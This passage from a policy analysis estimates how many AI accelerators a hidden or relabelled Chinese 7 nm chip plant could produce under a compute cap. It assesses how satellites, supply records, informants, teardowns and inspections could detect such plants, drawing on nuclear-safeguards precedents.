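SMIC doesn't publish the number of immersion exposures in its 7 nm process, but 40 is a reasonable assumption for a process without EUV. ASML designs its immersion scanners to expose about 275 or more wafers an hour, which would be nearly 200,000 a month if they never stopped. Maintenance, test wafers and waiting time reduce that, so this estimate assumes half, or 100,000. The plant would then need 3,000 × 40 ÷ 100,000 = 1.2 scanners, or two in practice.

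At 60 exposures per wafer and only 50,000 exposures a month per scanner, the plant would need four scanners. Its operators might add a fifth as a spare, since a breakdown would otherwise stop the line. Five scanners would be only about one in twenty of those that Chinese buyers received from ASML in 2024.

This also makes the Chinese-made scanners more important than they seem from national totals, because a handful could equip a hidden plant even if they turned out to be slow.

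Small Chinese 7 nm lines have no published figures for floor space, power or staff, so estimates have to start from larger plants and rough assumptions. TSMC's joint plant in Dresden is meant to employ about 2,000 people and process 40,000 wafers a month at 28 to 12 nm. Scaling down in proportion gives 150 people for 3,000 wafers a month, but roughly 300 to 600 is more realistic because even a small plant needs at least one of every kind of machine, and people to run it on every shift.

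At one to two square metres of cleanroom per wafer of monthly capacity, a plant making 3,000 wafers a month would need 3,000 to 6,000 m², less than a football pitch. If each wafer takes 1,500 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, the plant would draw about 6 to 12 megawatts. Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such fabs would be too large and complex to be feasible. Complexity is a good reason to doubt that a hidden plant would succeed, since even experienced Chinese plants take a long time to get 7 nm working. Size is a weaker reason for chips like the 910C, which are well behind the frontier. A line with four scanners would fit inside a plant like those PXW and SiEn already run, alongside its declared production.

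Powering the finished chips would be much harder than powering the plant. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts. At that rate, a year's output would need around 370 megawatts, at least thirty times what the plant itself uses. Ascends would probably need more, since they do less computation per watt than Nvidia's chips.

### Does memory or logic set the limit?

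Each 910C carries 128 GB of HBM in eight stacks. Packaging ruins some chips along with their memory, so the plant would have to buy stacks for all 576,000 accelerators it started each year, or 4.6 million stacks.

China cannot make that many memory stacks yet. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's later estimate is lower. It estimated that CXMT and the smaller XMC supplied enough memory in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each. The same number of gigabytes would be enough for 180,000 910Cs, about 40% of what the plant could finish. A plant processing only 1,200 wafers a month would use all of that memory, leaving none for Huawei's declared chips.

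So at present memory sets the limit, and a state would have three ways around it.

The first is a stockpile. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the American ban took full effect, enough to supply the plant for nearly three years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share during 2026. A state that planned ahead for a cap could have set some aside, but Chinese chip designers have been so short of memory that this would have meant making fewer chips.

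The second possible source of HBM is smuggling. Reuters reported in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (October 2026) that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte, which it calls very conservative, a year's memory for the plant would cost about $1.1 billion, and a government could afford even several times that. Getting enough HBM would be harder. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM smuggled in 2026 would be enough for only 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, about a tenth of what the plant would need, though it calls this estimate highly speculative.

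The third way is to use ordinary memory. Huawei calls the memory on its Ascend 950PR HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR phone memory. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor for HBM. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei has already found a way to make accelerators in bulk without scarce HBM, since it planned 750,000 950PRs for 2026. That would also explain how Huawei could make 1.5 million Ascends that year when SemiAnalysis had doubted it could reach one million.

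Ordinary memory is plentiful in China. CXMT alone runs three DRAM fabs that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. But the 950PR's memory moves data at half the speed of the 910C's, so Huawei sells the chip mainly for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt before it answers. SemiAnalysis thinks chips with slower memory are unsuitable for the leading language models. A hidden plant could make such chips at full capacity, but they would be much less useful for the work a cap is meant to prevent.

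The memory limit will not last. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Yields should improve too. If CXMT reaches those levels, a hidden plant in 2028 could probably get all the memory it needs, as long as someone hid the deliveries.

### What the plant could make before anyone found it

How long a hidden plant can run matters as much as its size. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's article on Huawei's revenue. A new plant would therefore produce no usable chips for most of its first year.

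The table assumes a new line's output rises evenly from zero to 3,000 wafers a month over twelve months, with a 40% die yield throughout. Time is measured from the day the agreement takes effect. The figures are numbers of finished 910Cs, with H100-equivalents in brackets.

| State of the plant on the first day | Found after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running at full capacity | 230,000 (184,000) | 461,000 (369,000) | 922,000 (737,000) |
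| Running, but with only the HBM that Chinese makers supplied to Huawei in 2026 | 90,000 (72,000) | 180,000 (144,000) | 360,000 (288,000) |
| Equipped, with the first production wafers going in | 0 | 26,000 (20,000) | 384,000 (307,000) |
| Mature plant that needs a year of conversion first | 0 | 0 | 26,000 (20,000) |
| Empty site | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new lines would produce more if the delay were shorter than eight months. Epoch AI allows five months from wafer to finished chip, which would give the newly equipped plant 78,000 accelerators after a year instead of 26,000. But a new plant is unlikely to start with a 40% yield, so its first-year figures are probably too high. The figures for the empty site are zero because construction alone would take most of two years, and Huawei's plant at Guanlan was expected to take more than three years to reach full operation.

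The table leaves out unfinished chips. A plant running at full capacity would have about 24,000 wafers in progress at any time, enough for another 300,000 accelerators. The state would lose these wafers if inspectors sealed the building, but it could keep finishing them for months if it refused to let inspectors in.

Even the smaller chip counts could be enough to break a strict cap. On the same assumptions as before, the 26,000 chips that a new plant might finish in its first year could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about two and a half weeks. They would need nearly five years to reach a limit of 10^27.

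Die yield affects the formula's result more than anything except the size of the plant. Raising the yield from 20% to 60% triples output, whereas perfect packaging would raise it by only a quarter. Present memory supplies would cut the output of a plant with a 40% yield by about 60%, and a better yield would not help until the plant found more memory. But whether the plant is already running on the first day matters more than any of these. After a year, a plant that was already running would have made about eighteen times as many accelerators as one that was just starting up.

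## Would monitors find a hidden or relabelled plant?

The number of chips a hidden plant can make depends largely on how long it runs before anyone notices. Monitors have to find out that a plant exists, which is the hard part if it is undeclared, and what it makes, which is the hard part if it has been relabelled.

Most methods are much better at one of these tasks than the other. The table roughly rates each method against a 7 nm line that processes 3,000 wafers a month.

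| Method | Finding an undeclared plant | Finding out what a known plant makes |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good for a new building, useless for a new line in an old one | Poor |
| Power and water use | Poor | Poor |
| Sales records for machines | Good for imports, poor for Chinese machines | Fair, since they show what the plant could make |
| Sales records for materials | Fair | Good while China imports the materials |
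| Hiring and informants | Good but unpredictable | Good but unpredictable |
| Corporate records | Good if the plant belongs to a registered company | Poor |
| Teardowns of finished chips | Poor | Good for chips on sale, but rarely identify the building |
| Inspections | Only useful once there is an address | Best |

### What shows from outside

Wasil and colleagues think satellites could detect both chip plants and data centres by their appearance and heat. The evidence for this comes from data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They think cooling explains the difference. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, and large cooling towers look odd on such a small building.

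A small fab would draw a similar amount of power, about 6 to 12 megawatts, but would look less odd. It would use roughly 2 kilowatts per square metre of cleanroom, compared with 5 in the data centre, and the rest of the building would spread the heat further. Large buildings also often have cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey that found them on 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

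Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary chip plants draw a high, steady load day and night, as data centres do. A Chinese utility could list such customers, and a hidden fab might be among them, but its load would not reveal which node it was running.

Monitors would learn little more from water use. Fabs rinse wafers many times in very pure water. If each wafer takes 5 to 10 cubic metres, the small plant would use 500 to 1,000 cubic metres a day, which a city water company would notice at a site registered as a warehouse. At a plant that already processes 40,000 wafers a month, the extra use would probably look like normal variation.

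The Guanlan sites are the best real example of what satellites can do, but the images probably confirmed what sources had already told the newspaper that published them. Satellites are good for checking a known address, but searching all of China's industrial districts for a building with no obvious distinguishing feature is much harder. Satellite images would not have helped with Huali's Fab 6, where the reported 7 nm work began inside an existing plant.

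A state could also build underground. Scher and Thiergart list geophysical methods that can detect underground construction, but these methods alone would not show what the space was for.

### Following the machines and materials

To find undeclared fabs, Baker suggests combining satellites and other national technical means with monitoring of the companies that supply fabs, then using challenge inspections to resolve suspicions about particular sites. Supplier records are probably the strongest of these methods. Three of the Huawei-linked plants were large customers of the leading foreign toolmakers, so the toolmakers must have known what equipment those plants had before the public did.

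Machine sales also limit what a plant's operator can credibly claim, because a plant with no immersion scanners cannot make 7 nm chips. Wasil and colleagues point out that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines, or even the floor area, to work out the most chips a site could make.

The records of scanners would have to be very accurate, because a small plant needs only two to five. If China had 400 immersion scanners and inspectors could account for 98% of them, the other eight would be enough for one to four hidden plants. Some of the eight might be in storage, in repair or broken up for parts, so inspectors would have to investigate each one.

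Chinese-made scanners weaken the method further, because only their makers have the sales records, and those makers would be under the authority of the state that might be cheating.

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem. Under Additional Protocols, the stronger of the two main types of inspection agreement, a state must report where it makes centrifuges, even if the factory holds no nuclear material. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further, providing for continuous monitoring of centrifuge production and requiring Iran to seek approval for many nuclear-related purchases abroad. An equivalent for chips would put inspectors inside China's scanner makers and probably SiCarrier. China would be reluctant to accept this because it would expose the companies it relies on to get around American controls.

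Materials could reveal more about a relabelled plant. If a 28 nm wafer needs ten immersion exposures and a 7 nm wafer needs forty, a plant that processes 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm would make 400,000 exposures. Secretly moving 3,000 of those wafers to 7 nm would raise the total to 490,000 and increase the plant's use of immersion resist by about 22%, without changing the number of wafers it bought. China imports nearly all of this resist, so foreign suppliers would see the increase, though the plant could attribute it to growth or wasted batches.

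Scher and Thiergart doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Their objection is fair here, since AI chips and 7 nm phone processors are made with the same resist. An unexplained increase in resist use at a supposedly mature plant would show that it was doing advanced work, but not that it was making accelerators.

Even a false declaration can help, because inspectors can check it against purchases. Baker describes how Syria told inspectors that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms. But the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the building that inspectors suspected of being a reactor was destroyed. A plant that claimed to make car chips would likewise need a consistent explanation for every machine and chemical it ordered.

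### People and paper

Most of what outsiders know about what the Huawei-linked plants make came from informants. Industry managers described SiEn's 14 nm test production, and unnamed sources described Huawei's plant at Guanlan and Huali's 7 nm work. Informants can help expose both hidden and relabelled plants because an engineer at a plant knows where it is and what it makes. They can also be wrong, as the anonymous post about a new SwaySure plant may have been.

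If a hidden plant had 300 to 600 workers, any of them could become an informant, as could its suppliers, builders and former employees. Hiring would also leave traces, since a new plant has to attract experienced engineers. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the experts whose skills a covert programme would need, and estimate that there are hundreds to thousands of them. The group may be that small for the most advanced chips, but for 7 nm chips China could also draw on engineers at SMIC and the hundreds that Huawei reportedly hired from foreign companies.

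Wasil and colleagues propose paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to, and three people shared $83 million after reporting misconduct at Merrill Lynch. A treaty body would have no penalties to share, so governments would need to fund the rewards. Wasil and colleagues accept that a determined state could stop employees from contacting anyone, and suggest interviewing employees regularly as a partial remedy. Interviews would help only at plants inspectors already know about, and a Chinese engineer might reasonably fear prosecution for speaking openly.

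Corporate records are very good for finding companies. SwaySure, for example, appeared in commercial databases with its owner's name within three months of its founding. But the records contain little information about products, and a state that wanted to hide a plant completely could build it as a military site with no registered company.

### Taking finished chips apart

In a teardown, a laboratory opens a chip, photographs its layers and compares them with known designs and processes. This can provide physical evidence that is hard to explain away, such as the TSMC die found in Huawei's Ascend 910B.

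A teardown requires a chip, which is easy to get when Huawei sells it and much harder when a government keeps it for itself. Chips from a hidden plant would probably go straight to a hidden data centre, where no laboratory could buy one. A teardown also cannot show how many similar chips exist.

Laboratory analysis of a chip may not identify the plant that made it. A laboratory can usually tell TSMC's chips from SMIC's because the companies use different processes. But if Huawei's engineers copied SMIC's process at SiEn, dies from the two plants might look much the same.

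Inspectors could make better use of teardowns than journalists can, by taking chips at random from declared data centres and checking whether a declared plant could have made each one. A chip that matched no declared process would be strong evidence of an undeclared source. Even now, a teardown would probably show whether the undisclosed maker of the memory on Huawei's Atlas 350 card is Chinese or foreign.

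### Inside the plant

Inspection is the best way to establish what a plant makes. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine the machines and sample partly finished chips. They give the EUV scanner as an example of a machine to look for, but it is a poor marker of AI chip production in China.

Die size would be more informative. A wafer holds about 80 dies the size of those in the Ascend 910C, or roughly 460 Kirin phone processors, and an inspector could see that difference without special knowledge of the circuits. Die size would not be conclusive, because some server and network chips are also very large, and newer Ascends use smaller dies. But operators who claimed to make phone processors would have to explain why their wafers held only 80 dies.

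Baker suggests inspectors could check output by installing counters on the machines or their power supplies, comparing output with purchases of materials, verifying the floor plan to look for hidden rooms, and monitoring everything that leaves the site. The last idea has a precedent. Between them, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed monitors at three missile plants on each other's territory, with 30 near each plant. The monitors stayed outside the buildings and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Wafers are much easier to hide. A plant's 3,000 wafers a month would fit in 120 standard boxes of 25, or about four boxes a day, so monitors would have to open almost everything.

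Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections, including cameras, inventory audits and interviews, as feasible within a year. The rating means only that the technology exists, and it assumes political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic.

Fab inspections are less prominent in other proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found fab inspections in only three: those by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and several co-authors, is not among the three. According to the comparison, it includes tracking chip production, satellite images, signals intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews. The count may be too strict, because it also leaves out the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose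 Article VI provides for monitoring of chip plants.

A challenge inspection would let inspectors demand entry to a site that was not on China's list. Additional Protocols allow nuclear inspectors to visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, though the state may offer alternatives if it cannot provide access. A chip plant could remove its wafers in a day. A wafer spends about three months in a 7 nm line, so a plant starting 3,000 wafers a month would hold about 9,000, or 360 boxes, which would fit in a few lorries. Moving the wafers partway through processing could ruin many of them, and China would still need to explain why a line of working machines held no wafers.

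Scanners take weeks to dismantle and install, so a plant could not remove them in a day. A challenge inspection could therefore quickly show whether an undeclared building contained a scanner. Inspectors would need much longer to establish whether a declared 28 nm plant had made accelerators the month before.

### The claim that covert fabs are not feasible

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about preventing secret chip production than about finding hidden data centres. They expect the size and complexity of covert fabs to remain an obstacle in the coming years, and they also point to the small number of plants and suppliers. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging, where no rival has comparable scale or yield. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and only ASML makes EUV machines. They argue that governments could therefore track every new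 chip, or stop production altogether if tracking failed.

All four describe the world market well, but China has been building a separate supply chain because it has lost access to much of that market.

SMIC makes logic dies for Huawei at 7 nm, and SJ Semiconductor packages chips. Both operate at a far smaller scale than TSMC, but a state evading a cap needs only enough chips for a banned training run.

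The HBM premise holds up best, because China's own supply is still small, but CXMT's expansion should gradually weaken it.

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines has kept China at around 7 nm, but it does not prevent production at that node, because Chinese buyers already have many immersion scanners.

The strongest part of the argument is the complexity of chipmaking. But a hidden line with engineers from SMIC or Huawei would be more likely to succeed than a new company working alone, especially inside an existing plant that already had clean air, gases, pure water and trained staff.

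Koopmanschap and Barten's claim is therefore probably right for frontier chips, but a compute cap needs it to hold for older chips too. The cap limits the number of operations in a training run, and older chips can also perform those operations.

Scher and Thiergart make a similar mistake. They wrote in November 2024 that tracking critical parts such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert chip production for years, unless other ways of making chips became viable. But SMIC had already made 7 nm chips without EUV the year before. Wasil and colleagues describe China's situation better, since they list making chips locally and using older chips as ways to avoid customs checks.

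Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become easier to build as training needs less computing power. They argue that this will matter less than it seems, because data centres will become impossible to find before fabs do. Estimates of power use support this argument for a standalone plant. A training run of 10^24 operations needs the equivalent of about 390 H100s, which would draw roughly 0.4 megawatts, while a small fab would draw 15 to 30 times as much. This is a good reason to concentrate on fabs while they are still easier to find. It does not apply to a secret line inside a declared plant, where the size of the line would not reveal it.

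### What nuclear inspectors found on their own

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked national declarations of nuclear material for about half a century and has a strong record at declared sites. Baker reviewed the agency's performance and found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb, from a site under its full inspection agreements.

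The International Atomic Energy Agency has a much weaker record on undeclared sites than on declared ones. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while the standard safeguards agreements were in force, and inspectors missed them. Those agreements focused on declared sites, partly because negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find the others.

Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. Iraq was an exception because the UN Security Council had given inspectors unusual powers after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the site in any of the four. The sample is small, and nearly all the evidence comes from states without an Additional Protocol,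 so a stronger inspection system might do better.

States seem to have avoided cheating at places where inspectors were counting material. If the same happened with chips, good inspections at declared plants would shift the incentive from relabelling towards undeclared plants. A treaty that provided only for inspections of declared plants could therefore miss production at undeclared ones.

Tips can also come late. Israel bombed the suspected Syrian reactor before Western agencies told the IAEA about it, and the IAEA took several more years to conclude that the building had very likely been one. Identifying a banned product can be slow even when intelligence agencies are watching closely. The United States accused Russia of violating a treaty on intermediate-range missiles about five years after Russia began developing the missile. According to Baker, it may have been impossible to recognise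 the missile as a violation until the later stages of testing. A chip plant that has begun preparing for 7 nm production could be similarly hard to recognise.

Proving that nothing is hidden is also difficult. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with the stronger agreements in force. Most of these states were probably not hiding anything. An inspectorate for chips might go years without reaching a conclusion in a country with as many fabs as China.

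The comparison is too optimistic about physical evidence. Enriching uranium leaves distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces and send to a laboratory. They found unexplained uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Chip plants use unusual chemicals, but traces would show only that someone had made chips, and plants that make car chips use many of the same chemicals. Inspectors who arrived after a plant had removed its machines and wafers might find nothing to show that it had made accelerators.

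Advanced chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material in another respect. Baker notes that their supply chain is much more concentrated. That advantage is shrinking in China as domestic toolmakers improve, but for now it still applies to immersion scanners and photoresist.

### How quickly the Huawei-linked plants came to light

The Huawei-linked plants offer a rough test of how well detection works without inspections. Public sources give a starting date for only a few of them. The table measures the time from the company's founding, or from the start of construction where that is the only date available, until the plant was first named publicly. It also includes Huali's Fab 6, which was not part of the alleged network, because it is the best example of a conversion inside a declared plant. The last column runs to the end of November 2026.

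| Plant | From start to public naming | From start to a published Huawei link | Unclear about its products | Time since naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwaySure | 3 months | 17 months | Whether it will make HBM | 53 months |
| PXW | 18 months at most | 26 months at most | Which mature chips it makes | 47 months |
| Huawei's plant, Guanlan | 29 to 40 months | Same | Whether it makes 7 nm chips in quantity | 18 months |
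| SiCarrier site, Guanlan | 29 to 40 months | Same at most | Whether it also processes wafers | 18 months |
| Huali Fab 6, 7 nm work | Under 11 months | 4 to 14 months | Whether it makes 7 nm chips in quantity | 12 months |

The figures for Guanlan are ranges because the satellite comparison gives only a starting year, 2022. Huali's research began sometime in 2025.

In every case, the plant's existence became public within about three and a half years, and sometimes much sooner. That could give other governments time to ask for an inspection before a plant is fully operating. The Guanlan plant was reportedly at least a year from full operation when it became public in May 2025, and Huali's 7 nm work became public before small-scale production was due to start.

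Identifying what the plants make has been much harder. PXW has been on the Entity List for nearly four years, and published accounts still differ on its products. Some of the delay has an innocent explanation, because SwaySure had not finished its first production line and so there was little to identify.

The delay would matter if a plant were running. A plant operating at its full capacity of 3,000 wafers a month, with a 40% die yield and enough memory, would make about 690,000 Ascend 910Cs in 18 months, which is how long outsiders have been unsure about Guanlan. With only the HBM that Chinese makers supplied in 2026, it would make about 270,000. There is no sign that Huawei's plant has produced anything like this many chips.

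Governments probably knew more than the table shows, since Washington listed PXW before the trade group's briefing. In the nuclear record, too, intelligence agencies knew about a site before inspectors did. A treaty could shorten the delay further by giving inspectors the right to enter, which nobody had at any of these plants.

### The plants that nobody found

The table includes only plants that somebody found. If a sixth plant started in 2022 and nobody has noticed it, its delay is already about four years or more, but it is not in the table. The average delay for all plants could therefore be much longer than the table's average. Recent plants are also more likely to be missing, because a plant that began in 2024 and takes four years to be found will not appear until 2028.

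Ecologists estimate the number of animals they have not seen by comparing two separate counts. They multiply the counts and divide by the number of animals that appear in both. Applied to the network, the 2023 list had five companies and the 2025 list had six, with five in common:

estimated total = 5 × 6 ÷ 5 = 6

That would suggest the two lists together had found every company, but the formula works only if the counts are independent. These probably were not, since the later list drew on information from American officials who had followed the earlier reports. When both counts miss the same things, such as a military site, the estimate is too low even if the lists agree perfectly.

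Baker discusses a similar problem with nuclear weapons and gives reasons to think that few secret programmes have stayed secret. States often want others to know that they have a bomb, because it deters attack and brings prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. States have less reason to disclose hidden chip production. A government that had trained a banned model might eventually want to announce the model, but it would gain little from announcing the plant that made the chips.

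There was also little reason to hide the Huawei-linked plants themselves, only Huawei's role in them. A state that built a plant to break a compute cap would try to hide the building too, and the plants in the table don't show how long it could stay hidden.
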